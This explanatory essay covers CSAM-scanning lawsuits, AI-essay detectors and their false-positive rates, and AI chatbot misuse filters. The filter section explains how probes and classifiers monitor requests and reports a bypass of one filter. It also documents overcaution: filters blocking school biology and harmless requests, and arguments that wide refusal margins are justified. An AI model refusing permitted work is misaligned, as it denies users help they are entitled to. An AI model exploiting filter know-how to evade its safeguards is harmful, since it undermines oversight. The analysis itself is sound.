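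Since the withdrawal, victims have sued Apple for not scanning. Two of them, using the names Amy and Jessica, filed a proposed class action in 2024 over images of their abuse on iCloud. They sought $32.8 billion for about 2,680 victims and an order forcing Apple to change iCloud. BNN Bloomberg's *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material on iCloud* (2026) reports that Judge Noël Wise dismissed the case on 14 July 2026 and the plaintiffs may not file it again. She relied on Section 230, the US law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. She also held that no law requires companies to look for CSAM proactively, and said lawmakers would have to fix the problem. According to Law360's *Apple Again Beats Suit Over CSAM Detection Failures*, she wrote that the victims "deserve better". Their lawyers said they were considering an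 appeal.

West Virginia's attorney general took a different approach and sued Apple under consumer protection law in February 2026, according to *A West Virginia lawsuit against Apple will remain in West Virginia courts* (Sellers, 2026). The state argues that Apple's business practices and design decisions shield abuse images from detection. In July a federal court sent the case back to the state courts, according to *W.Va. CSAM suit against Apple remanded back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026), and no court had yet decided whether Apple broke the law by choosing not to scan.

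## AI-text detectors in universities

Microsoft identifies about 3 in every million items it scans as CSAM. AI writing in student essays is tens of thousands of times more common, so even a mediocre detector can be right about most of the essays it flags. Universities choose to run these detectors, and the best ones now rarely flag human writing. A wrong flag can still leave a student with a lower grade or a disciplinary record, and it is hard to disprove because a finished essay contains little evidence of how the student wrote it.

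### What a score measures

Most detectors are classifiers trained on essays by people and by AI models. In *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, Hao (2026) describes two ways to build them. In one, the developer chooses which features of the text to use, so a user can find out why the program flagged an essay. In the other, a neural network learns from the raw text. It tends to be slightly more accurate, but its decisions are hard to explain, and it may do much worse on new topics or new AI models. Hao also warns against asking a chatbot whether an essay is AI-written, because this produces many false positives and false negatives.

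AI-text detectors commonly measure perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text's words are to a language model. AI models tend to produce likely words, so their prose usually has low perplexity. But people write predictable prose too, especially in a second language or in a technical field with standard phrases.

Turnitin, best known for its plagiarism checker, sells an AI detector that universities use. According to UW-Superior's *How to Use and Interpret Turnitin AI Writing Detection*, the software cuts an essay into overlapping segments, scores each one and shows the instructor the average. A score of 60% therefore does not mean a 60% chance that the student used AI. Steptoe's *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education*, a law firm's guidance for universities, nevertheless describes detector scores as likelihoods.

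People misread error rates in the same way. Pangram, another detector company, claims a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000. *Scanning for Pangram errors*, a post in the newsletter Very Fine Print by the organizer of a romance book community, takes this to mean that only 1 in 10,000 flagged texts was written by a human, which confuses the false positive rate with the false discovery rate.

### The 2023 study of second-language essays

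Critics of detectors still cite *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023), an early experiment that tested seven popular detectors on 91 human-written essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The average false positive rate was 61.3%. Of the 91 essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven. The same detectors made almost no mistakes on 88 essays by American eighth-graders.

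If the seven detectors had made independent mistakes at that average rate, all of them would have flagged about 3 of the same essays. They all flagged 18, because they shared a tendency to flag text with low perplexity, and those 18 essays had significantly lower perplexity than the rest. After ChatGPT was used to enrich the vocabulary of all the essays, the average false positive rate fell to 11.6%.

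The finding that detectors disadvantage non-native writers held for the detectors and essays tested, but not for all detectors. Schnell describes a study by Jiang and colleagues, who built detectors specifically for essays from the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants. They reported near-perfect results and no disadvantage for non-native writers.

### Which detectors now rarely err

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial detectors and a free one, RoBERTa, on 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020 and on matching passages by four AI models. With each detector's threshold set at the middle of its scale, Pangram flagged none of the human passages, Originality.ai about 0.1%, GPTZero 0.7% and RoBERTa 95%.

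Originality.ai had a low false positive rate but missed 37% of the passages written by one AI model, Claude Opus 4. Pangram and GPTZero missed less than 3% of each model's passages. All the detectors were less accurate on short text. On passages under 50 words, Pangram wrongly flagged 1.9% of product reviews and 2.5% of restaurant reviews, and GPTZero did slightly worse.

The human passages were news stories, blogs, novels, résumés and reviews, so they could not show how the detectors handle writing by applicants or students. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) used 7,462 applications to an American master's program in public policy, each with at least five essays. They counted any flag from the first three of the six admissions cycles as a false positive, because those cycles came before ChatGPT could have had much effect. ChatGPT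 came out one day before the 2022 deadline, though, so a few of that year's flags may have been correct.

| Detector and setting | Essays wrongly flagged | Applicants with at least one wrong flag |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram, "AI" only | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| GPTZero, "AI" only, high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero, "AI" only, any confidence | 0.3–0.4% | 1.3–1.8% |
| GPTZero, "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |
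| Pangram, "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

With Pangram, counting the "mixed" label as a flag raised the average share of wrongly accused applicants from 0.3% to between 6% and 12%, depending on which of the three years was tested. A university that quotes a detector's false positive rate therefore needs to know which labels the rate counts as flags. The label also depends on what text the user submits. Isley and colleagues removed headers and essay questions before scanning, which changed the label of 1,015 essays, mostly from AI to something else.

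The two leading detectors had similar results on published writing. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, ran both on 306 academic abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and neither flagged any. Epoch AI, a research group, ran the versions available in June 2026 on 495 passages by well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all from before 2022. Neither flagged any, but Originality.ai flagged 19, including 16 of the 165 fiction passages. That is about 35 times the rate Jabarian and Imas had measured for an earlier version of the same company's product on different texts. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports no flags from Pangram or GPTZero on 200 human texts from a public benchmark, though a vendor can train on a public benchmark.

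In the largest of these tests of a commercial detector on published writing, Pangram flagged 1 of 5,000 abstracts that a scientific journal had published before ChatGPT's release (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026, *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*). The false positive rate for such abstracts could be as high as 0.11%.

Free detectors vary widely in their false positive rates. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 of them on academic manuscripts by non-native English speakers. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, six detectors flagged between 88% and 100%, three flagged between 17% and 25%, and four flagged less than 1%. A low false positive rate does not make a detector useful, because it may flag very little of anything, including AI text. Binoculars flagged almost none of the manuscripts, but Nakajima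 and Mizuno found that, for every AI model tested, it and three other free detectors each missed more than two thirds of the abstracts the model had rewritten.

### Vendors' claims against outside tests

Across tests of published and benchmark text, Pangram wrongly flagged 1 of about 8,000 human passages. That fits the company's claim of 1 in 10,000, but would also fit a rate several times higher. The rate on admissions essays was higher. If 0.3% of applicants with five essays each get a wrong flag, the rate per essay is about 0.06%, or 1 in 1,700, which is six times Pangram's figure but still very low. The comparison is fair to Pangram because its own explanation, *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* (Emi, 2025), defines a false positive as a human text that the detector labels as AI.

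Turnitin is harder to assess because none of these outside tests included it, and its figures come from its own tests. Seven weeks after launching its detector in April 2023, Turnitin (2023) reported that real-world use was giving different results from its laboratory. It then ran 800,000 papers written before ChatGPT through the detector and put the false positive rate below 1%, but only for documents in which the detector marks more than 20% of the text as AI-written. It found more mistakes below 20%, so it added an asterisk to those scores. It also raised the minimum document length from 150 words to 300.

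The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool* gives more precise results from Turnitin's tests, with a false positive rate of 0.7% on the 800,000 papers and a sensitivity of 84.2% on about 7,000 documents with human and AI writing. Turnitin also gives a "sentence-level false positive rate" of about 4%, which it explains as 4 human sentences in every 100 that the software highlights, which would make it a false discovery rate.

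A detector that worked well on older AI models can also fail on new ones. Nakajima and Mizuno tested new models using detectors trained on abstracts rewritten by older models from the same company, with each detector set to flag 1% of human abstracts. The detectors still caught more than 85% of the rewrites from most new models, but only 27% from GPT-5 and 4% from Meta's Muse-Glimmer. Pangram also missed most of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites. If a vendor retrains its detector in response, a university relying on a test of the earlier version will not know whether the false positive rate changed too.

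### When the target is common

By 14 May 2023 Turnitin had scanned 38.5 million submissions and marked more than 20% of the text as AI-written in 9.6% of them. If the company's figures for sensitivity and false positive rate were accurate, about 11% of the submissions were AI-written and about 240,000 flags, or 6.5% of the total, were wrong. The other flags would have correctly identified AI text, but not necessarily misconduct, because some teachers had allowed or even assigned the use of AI.

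The table applies the same two rates to 10,000 essays.

| Share of essays that are AI-written | AI essays flagged | Honest essays flagged | Precision | Chance that an honest essay is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84 | 69 | 55% | 0.7% |
| 12% | 1,010 | 62 | 94% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 4,210 | 35 | 99% | 0.7% |

The base rate depends on what counts as AI-written. *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, an article by Do, the founder of an education technology company, cites a 2026 Higher Education Policy Institute survey of British undergraduates. In the survey, 94% used generative AI for assessed work, but only 12% put AI-generated text directly into their submissions, up from 3% in 2024. A flag that means "this student used AI somehow" would almost always be right, even if the software chose essays at random. A flag that means "AI wrote this text" is more informative, but its base rate is much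 lower. The share of essays may be lower than 12%, because some of those students may have done it only once.

The admissions data limit the possible share of wrong flags without requiring a guess at the base rate. GPTZero flagged 29.4% of essays in 2025. Going by earlier years, it would have wrongly flagged at most about 0.3% of essays even if all of them had been honest, so at most about 1 flag in 100 was wrong.

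High precision lets a university trust its flags, but it does not lower an honest student's risk of being flagged, which is the same in every row. An honest student who is flagged may even be worse off when cheating is common, because teachers then have good reason to believe the detector over the student.

### One student over forty essays

If a detector scans all 40 essays that an honest student writes for a degree, and its errors are independent, a false positive rate of 1% gives the student a 33% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). A rate of 1 in 10,000 gives a 0.4% chance.

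| False positive rate per essay | Source of the rate | Chance of at least one false flag in 40 essays | Students affected per 10,000 honest ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Turnitin's upper limit | 33% | 3,300 |
| 0.7% | Turnitin's own test | 24% | 2,450 |
| 0.06% | Pangram on admissions essays | 2.4% | 240 |
| 0.02% | Pangram on published abstracts | 0.8% | 80 |
| 0.01% | Pangram's claim | 0.4% | 40 |

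Treating errors as independent is reasonable for the admissions essays. In 2022, Pangram labeled 2.8% of essays "AI" or "mixed". If these errors had been independent, 13% of applicants with five essays each would have had at least one essay labeled this way. The actual figure was 11.9%, so the errors were only slightly concentrated on particular people.

False flags could be much more concentrated if a detector tends to misclassify a certain writing style. Suppose the 1% average came entirely from one student in 20, whose essays the detector wrongly flagged 20% of the time. Over 40 essays, each of those students would expect eight false flags, and the rest would expect none. A disciplinary panel would probably see a second or third flag as confirmation of the first, even though the same writing style might have caused them all.

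Running several detectors on one essay also raises the chance that at least one wrongly flags it. Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 detectors, each set to a 1% false positive rate, and counted an abstract as flagged if any detector flagged it. This flagged 11.9% of human-written abstracts. Independent errors would have produced 21%, so the detectors shared some of their mistakes. Even so, a teacher who tries detectors until one flags the essay has a much higher false positive rate than any single tool advertises.

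### Text that is partly AI

All these rates depend on classifying each text as either human or AI. But many students write a draft and ask an AI model to improve the English, or take an AI draft and rewrite it. Hao writes that no generally applicable method can reliably identify such mixed text.

Karr and colleagues had an AI model edit published abstracts, telling it to improve the prose and make at least some changes. Pangram flagged 64% of the edited abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and 80% of those from 2023 to 2025. GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%, respectively. At a university that allows AI editing, Pangram's 80% is a false positive rate, but at one that bans all AI use, it is the detector's sensitivity. The software can't determine which applies because it has no information about the university's rules or about whose ideas the text contains.

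Jabarian and Imas suggest that institutions set a "policy cap", the highest false positive rate they will accept, and adjust each detector's threshold to meet it. With a cap of 1 in 10,000, Pangram still missed only about 1% of the text from most AI models. A sample of 1,992 passages is too small to prove that a detector meets that cap, but using the same cap makes it easier to compare products whose scores mean different things. Jabarian and Imas also expect that a strict cap in education would protect students who use AI only for grammar. Jabarian, a native French speaker, told Tech & Learning in *Some AI Detection Tools Work Well, Others Fail, Says New Research* that he uses AI this way himself and should not be punished for it.

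The abstracts suggest that a stricter threshold would protect few of these students. When Karr and colleagues raised Pangram's threshold from 0.4 to 0.6, the share of recently published, AI-edited abstracts that it flagged fell only from 85% to 80%. Their editing instruction asked for more than grammar corrections, so the result may be too pessimistic for students who only fix spelling. But changing the threshold will do little for students who let an AI model rephrase whole sentences, and the university has to decide whether to allow such rephrasing.

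The original abstracts from 2023 to 2025 are also hard to interpret. Pangram flagged 14.9% of them and GPTZero 8.9%, but Karr and colleagues do not count these as false positives because some researchers had probably used AI. Results also varied by field, with Pangram flagging 2% of recent chemistry abstracts and 27% of those in theology. Different rates of AI use are a more likely explanation for most of this gap than Karr and colleagues' view that detectors treat academic styles unequally, because Pangram flagged none of the 74 older theology abstracts.

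### Unequal error rates between groups

The evidence that today's leading detectors are biased against non-native speakers is weak. Isley and colleagues looked for a higher false positive rate among international applicants and among people who had taken an English test, and found none. This is reassuring, but only a few dozen applicants were wrongly flagged, too few to rule out a moderate difference, and applicants to a selective master's program probably write better English than many first-year students. Isley and colleagues also did not compare applicants with and without disabilities.

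Some free detectors still respond to style as well as authorship. Park and colleagues compared 135,389 manuscripts with professionally edited versions, so the author and content stayed the same. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate from 25% to 32% and lowered MAGE's from 17% to 8%. The study had no comparison group of native speakers, so it does not measure bias against non-native speakers. One of the three researchers works for the company that did the editing.

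Do presents the 2023 result as a gap that should still shape policy, and warns that these tools misread Britain's many international students more than any other group. The newer evidence on Pangram and GPTZero does not support this claim, and there is no outside test of Turnitin here to settle the question for that tool.

Even if a detector had the same error rates for international and domestic students, the group that used AI more would be accused more often. In the 2025 admissions cycle, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones, mostly because international applicants used AI more. If international applicants used it mainly to correct or translate their own work, a university that treats every flag alike would punish them more often for something many teachers would accept.

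### What universities did

Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023. The university's *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023) applied Turnitin's figure of 1% for false positives to the 75,000 papers the university had submitted in 2022, and estimated that the detector could have wrongly labeled about 750 of them. Staff also objected that Turnitin had turned the feature on with less than a day's notice and would not explain how it worked, and they worried about non-native speakers and about sending student work to other companies.

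The calculation is sound for papers from 2022, almost none of which contained AI text. But it leaves out how many flags would have been right. If the detector had flagged 9.6% of the 75,000 papers, the share it flagged across all of Turnitin's customers in 2023, it would have produced 7,200 flags, of which at most about 750 would have been mistakes. With up to about one flag in ten wrong, someone who mainly wants to catch cheating might accept a flag as a reason to start a conversation, but not as proof.

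Montclair State University also turned off Turnitin's AI detector in November 2023. The university's *Automatic Detection of AI Writing* gives false positives as a reason and lists similar decisions at Michigan State, Northwestern and the University of Texas at Austin. These decisions came before the recent tests, but those tests did not cover Turnitin, so they give the universities little reason to turn its detector back on.

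Some institutions, by contrast, have acted on detector results. Nakajima and Mizuno report that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, ran every submission to its 2026 position paper track through Pangram and rejected 178 of them, or 18.4%, without review. Given about 970 submissions and Pangram's error rate on abstracts, probably no more than one of the rejected papers was wholly human-written. The more important uncertainty is how many of the 178 were written by people who used AI only to polish them.

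### The Adelphi case

Orion Newby was a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, in a program for students with autism. In autumn 2024 he submitted a history essay after receiving tutoring on it from the program. Turnitin's AI detector gave it a score of 100%. His professor gave him a zero and reported him for using AI. Newby denied it and submitted results from two other detectors that classed the essay as human-written. The university's academic integrity officer found him responsible and sent him to a plagiarism workshop. Newby appealed, and the same officer rejected the appeal.

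Newby sued, and on 28 January 2026 the Supreme Court in Nassau County, a New York trial court, ruled for him in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026). *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record For Student* (2026), a summary by the law firm Liebert Cassidy Whitmore, quotes the judge's finding that Adelphi's decision was "without valid basis and devoid of reason". Adelphi had not properly considered the contrary detector results, and it had broken its own rules, which promised students an adviser and a meaningful hearing. The court ordered the university to clear Newby's record.

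According to Newsday, Adelphi argued that Turnitin was reliable and that the professor had relied on the essay's content and his experience grading thousands of papers as well as the score. The court did not need to decide how accurate Turnitin is, and its ruling does not forbid universities to use detectors. A fair process had to weigh the contrary results, although they did not prove that Newby wrote the essay, since detectors also miss AI text.

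A university can also win a lawsuit without relying on a detector. Steptoe contrasts the case with that of a doctoral student whom the University of Minnesota expelled over alleged AI use in an exam. His examiners relied on differences from his earlier writing and on ideas the course had not covered. He sued, and a federal court dismissed his suit in October 2025 because he had received detailed notice, had an advocate, and could present evidence and appeal.

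### Using a flag to start an inquiry

Even critics of detectors often accept a flag as a reason to look more closely. Do argues that universities should treat a score that way, never as a verdict, and should publish the false positive rate they assume. Turnitin tells teachers to use the score to open a conversation with the student. A workshop guide from the University of Southern Mississippi says the score is neither a finding of authorship nor evidence that can stand alone. The guide also tells staff not to use the detector on texts under 300 words, which excludes most discussion posts, or over 30,000 words, which excludes many dissertations.

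The best argument for keeping detectors is that teachers are worse than the software at identifying AI-written text. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to rate up to 100 essays each, half of them AI-written according to GPTZero. The officers scored 0.70 on the accuracy index from the polygraph example, where guessing scores 0.5. About a third of the essays they thought were AI-written were human-written, according to GPTZero. They also gave lower marks to essays they suspected were AI-written, even after the researchers adjusted for quality. If a university bans detectors, some teachers will still act on their own suspicions without telling the student.

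A teacher can also use knowledge that the software lacks. At Turnitin's claimed rates, a flag multiplies the odds that an essay is AI-written by about 120. If a teacher initially puts the chance of AI writing at 5%, a flag raises it to about 86%. If the teacher has seen the student write equally well in class and puts the chance at 1 in 500, a flag raises it to only about 19%. These initial estimates are subjective and can reflect a teacher's prejudices, but ignoring what is known about the student would make the flag look stronger than it is.

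A student accused of using AI can also answer questions, unlike the unknown sender of a flagged file. The student can explain the argument, show drafts or open the document's version history. Hao describes a stronger form of this evidence for supervised exams, where software can record keystrokes, pauses and revisions. People stop and backtrack differently when composing a text than when copying one. These checks don't depend on the style that triggered the flag, so they can correct detector mistakes that rereading the essay can't.

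Even an inquiry can harm students. A flagged student may feel accused from the first email, and one who worked offline or threw away the drafts has little evidence of having written the work. Detectors often miss AI text disguised with rewriting software, so the students called in will include honest ones who used AI to polish their English, while many of the more determined cheats are not. The conversation protects students only if the teacher can drop the matter afterward. Newby denied the accusation and had two contrary test results, but neither changed the outcome until he went to court.

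## Misuse filters on AI chatbots

AI companies run misuse filters on chatbots to keep people from getting help with biological, chemical or computer attacks. Real attempts are presumably very rare, but missing one could be catastrophic, so companies have knowingly set some filters to block a great deal of harmless work. Unlike a student flagged by an essay detector, who can bring drafts to a meeting, a user who triggers a misuse filter gets no meeting, but usually loses only an answer or gets one from a weaker model.

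### How a filter handles a request

Filters scan the user's prompt, the model's answer, or the whole exchange. Because thoroughly checking every message would be expensive, companies often start with a cheaper check. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a two-stage filter for cyberattacks. A probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers the chatbot computes internally as it processes text, screens all traffic. It passes anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a separate language model trained as a classifier, which uses the probe's result in deciding whether to block the conversation.

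Google's researchers tested a variant in which the probe has two thresholds (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). A more expensive language model judges only the requests that score between them, so the company can control the cost by moving the thresholds closer together or further apart.

The company can then refuse a flagged request or pass it to a less capable model. Claude Fable 5.2, the public version of Anthropic's strongest model, hands flagged cybersecurity requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Opus 5, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Companies also review past conversations for patterns of misuse, and can suspend an account or, more rarely, report its owner to the police.

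### Wrong refusals per ten million requests

Anthropic has published error rates for its constitutional classifiers, which are filters trained from a written set of rules on what to allow and what to block. The first prototype refused too many harmless questions to be practical. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an improved version raised the refusal rate on ordinary user traffic by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on ordinary traffic. Nearly all of this traffic is harmless, so both figures are close to false positive rates.

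| Filter | Type of request | Share refused | Wrong refusals per 10 million harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Ordinary traffic | 0.38% (increase) | 38,000 |
| 2026 | Ordinary traffic | 0.05% | 5,000 |
| 2025 | Chemistry questions from MMLU, a set of school and college exam questions | 1.50% | 150,000 |
| 2025 | Chemistry questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions | 26.05% | 2.6 million |

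Even the lowest false positive rate gives low precision when real attempts are rare. If 10 out of ten million requests were real attempts to build a weapon and the 2026 filter caught them all, about 0.2% of its flags would be correct.

A filter's average error rate can hide a much higher rate for some users. If 1 in 100 ordinary requests were graduate-level chemistry, the 2025 filter would wrongly refuse about 26,000 chemistry requests in every ten million requests, more than two thirds of all its wrongful refusals. A typical user might never see a refusal, while a chemist would have about one in four questions refused. *Constitutional Classifiers* found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that the smaller ones lacked the necessary knowledge of chemistry.

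### Why a second check helps

Suppose a chatbot receives ten million harmless requests and 100 harmful ones.

1. A probe flags 99 of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones, which is 100,000.
2. A classifier reads only these 100,099 requests. It confirms 97 of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones, which is 5,000.
3. The filter blocks 5,097 requests. Its false positive rate is 1% × 5%, or 0.05%, and its precision has risen from 0.1% to 1.9%.

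The company can use a larger and better classifier because it runs on only 1% of the traffic. But a harmful request that the probe misses never reaches the classifier, so the probe's threshold has to be low, and most of its flags will be wrong.

The multiplication in step 3 works only if the classifier wrongly confirms 5% of the harmless requests *that the probe flagged*. A developer who tests the classifier on random traffic may get a much lower figure, because the harmless requests that the probe flags are mostly questions about vaccines, toxins and software bugs, which the classifier is also most likely to misjudge.

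| Share of the probe's wrong flags that the classifier confirms | Wrong blocks per 10 million harmless requests |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 |
| 30% | 30,000 |
| 60% | 60,000 |
| 100% | 100,000 |

In the last row, the classifier removes no errors. A company can find out which row describes its filter by having experts review a sample of the probe's flags and counting how many of the wrong ones the classifier also confirmed.

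Two checks can make the same errors because of how companies build them. For some experiments in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the researchers trained the probe on scores from a larger classifier, and such a probe will tend to repeat that classifier's mistakes. Both checks may also follow the same written rules. If the rules say to block all virology, two checks that apply them perfectly will both block a vaccine researcher's questions about viruses.

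The way the company combines the two scores also affects false positives. *Constitutional Classifiers++* averages them as log-odds, a scale on which 50% is zero. If the probe gives a harmless question a 90% chance of being harmful and the classifier gives it 5%, the average is about 41%. Averaging can cancel out errors that have different causes, but here the probe's mistake could get the question blocked if the threshold is below 41%, even though the better classifier gave it only a 5% chance of being harmful.

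### A filter that blocked school biology

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company's tests had found the model could give a malicious user significant help not available elsewhere, and that a narrower filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The company expected many false positives and accepted them.

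Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this approach a "safety margin". The company lowered the threshold so that the filter blocks some requests that are probably harmless, as well as those that are clearly harmful or could serve either attack or defense. A wider margin catches more real attempts disguised as ordinary work.

An anonymous tester tried 120 multiple-choice exam questions on Fable 5 before Anthropic narrowed the filter. According to *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, Fable 5 blocked 43 of them, while the older Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

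| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. With only 15 questions per subject, the rate for each subject is rough, but the filter clearly failed to distinguish schoolwork from research.

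Larger benchmarks show a similar effect. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the model's accuracy on the hardest GPQA questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank from second to 94th, in a test that triggered its safeguards. If every blocked question counted as wrong, the filter blocked about 40% of the questions.

Anthropic has since narrowed the filters several times.

| 2026 | Change | Reported effect |
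|---|---|---|
| July | Stricter cybersecurity classifier | More harmless coding and debugging requests flagged |
| August | Rewritten biology rules and a retrained classifier | About 85% fewer biology requests sent to a weaker model |
| September | Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code |
| November | Fable 5.2 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 |

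If the measurements are comparable, every 100 biology blocks at launch had fallen to about 9 by November, and every 100 cybersecurity blocks under the July classifier had fallen to about 16. These large improvements do not give a false positive rate, because Anthropic did not report the number of harmless requests or the share it blocked. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also gives a relative comparison, describing fewer unnecessary refusals than GPT-5.6 Sol and safer handling of harmful requests.

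Some of the drop also came from a change in the rules. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that the model may now look for software vulnerabilities but not write code to exploit them. Blocking a security engineer's request to check a program for vulnerabilities would have been correct in August, but the request was permitted in September. A filter can therefore block fewer requests without getting better at distinguishing permitted requests from prohibited ones.

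Removing the filter would not end wrong refusals, because companies also train the models to refuse some requests. *BioFirewall* (2026) gave models biological sequences to screen. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 82.8% of the toxins and 37.6% of the harmless sequences. Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% of the toxins and 6.6% of the harmless sequences. Half of Sonnet 5's refusals would concern toxins if toxins made up about 31% of the sequences sent to it. For Opus 4.8, that share is about 8%. Haiku 4.5 refused no sequences of either kind.

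### What a wrong flag costs

A false positive usually leaves the user with a worse answer. On a set of long tasks called Agents' Last Exam, *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed itself and 17.6% of those its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap only roughly measures the loss. By November the loss on some work was small. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards.

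A block can be more disruptive when software is doing the work. The anonymous tester got an error message citing the usage policy, with no fallback answer from a weaker model, and warned that one such error could halt a whole team of AI agents. If the company suspends an account, the user may lose access to all their work there. Several false flags on one topic can look like a pattern of misuse, as a burst of similar photos could have under Apple's plan.

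Users complained as soon as Fable 5 came out. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting of questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) says the interventions were a major complaint among developers. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

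### Why a company may accept so many errors

Meehl's ratio of the two kinds of mistake can be extreme for misuse filters. If a company judges that helping one attacker would be as bad as refusing a million harmless requests, it should block any request with more than about a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of being harmful. Almost everything such a filter blocks would be harmless, but using it could still be sensible.

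*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*, a review on the forum LessWrong, adds that users should compare the filtered model with what they would otherwise have. It estimates that roughly 5% of ordinary queries fall back to Opus. It argues that without the filter, Anthropic would not have released the model, and users would have had Opus for every query. The review still calls for the rate to fall to 1% and then 0.1%.

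This argument holds for someone who uses Fable mostly for other things, but a virologist whose every question goes to Opus gains nothing from the release.

### Separate access for professionals

Companies have responded by vetting some users and giving them looser filters. In May 2025 Anthropic was already exempting some users from its classifiers after checking whether their organizations were legitimate, followed its policies and kept information secure. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* invited organizations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for Mythos through two verification programs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a similar plan for cybersecurity, which limits the most advanced capabilities of GPT-6 Astra to a group of testers at first and gives defenders wider access later.

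Vetting separates users into two groups with different base rates of harmful requests. Suppose a company receives ten million requests that could serve either research or an attack, and 100 of them come from attackers. Professionals who pass the vetting send eight million of the requests, one of which is harmful.

| Group | Requests | Harmful | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 10 million | 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
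| Vetted professionals | 8 million | 1 | 1 in 8 million |
| Everyone else | 2 million | 99 | About 1 in 20,000 |

If the company blocks every request with more than a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of harm and cannot tell the groups apart, it has to block all ten million requests, except any whose content shows that they are much safer than average. Once it has vetted the professionals, it can answer them by default and block a request only when its content raises the odds of harm more than eightfold. It still blocks the other two million requests. Vetting reduces the number of honest requests refused from about ten million to about two million, but one attacker may get an answer. The company counts one such miss as equal to a million refusals, and vetting avoids about eight million.

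The base rate of misuse among unvetted users has risen fivefold, so a flag on one of them is now stronger evidence of misuse than before. This is worse for honest people who cannot get vetted, such as students, hobbyists and researchers without an institution. Foreign laboratories were also in this group when Mythos 5.1 launched in September, because only a set of US organizations had access.

Vetting, like a filter, produces false positives and false negatives. It turns away some legitimate applicants, and a company cannot easily measure how many attackers it approves because it expects to see almost none. Vetted users also give up some privacy, because Anthropic keeps Mythos conversations for 30 days by default for safety monitoring.

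A company can also loosen a filter by restricting users to a narrower task. According to Pogorelec, Claude Enterprise customers outside the cybersecurity program can still use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks whether they get fixed.

### The case against wide margins

The million-to-one ratio depends on how much the model adds to what an attacker could do anyway. In June 2026 the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity filter, and it imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model for everyone. Anthropic then found that several weaker models could identify the same software vulnerabilities, and that all the models it tested could reproduce the one working attack Fable 5 had written. Anthropic still trained the stricter classifier of July, which wrongly flagged programmers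 more often.

By Anthropic's account, the blocked work was routine defense, and failing to block it would have done little harm. A wide margin protects nobody if users can get the same answer from another company's model, and it may push them towards models with weaker safeguards. Anthropic replies that the margin also makes it harder to reach the dangerous capabilities beyond it. That is plausible, but the company has not published figures that would let outsiders judge how much protection each additional block adds.

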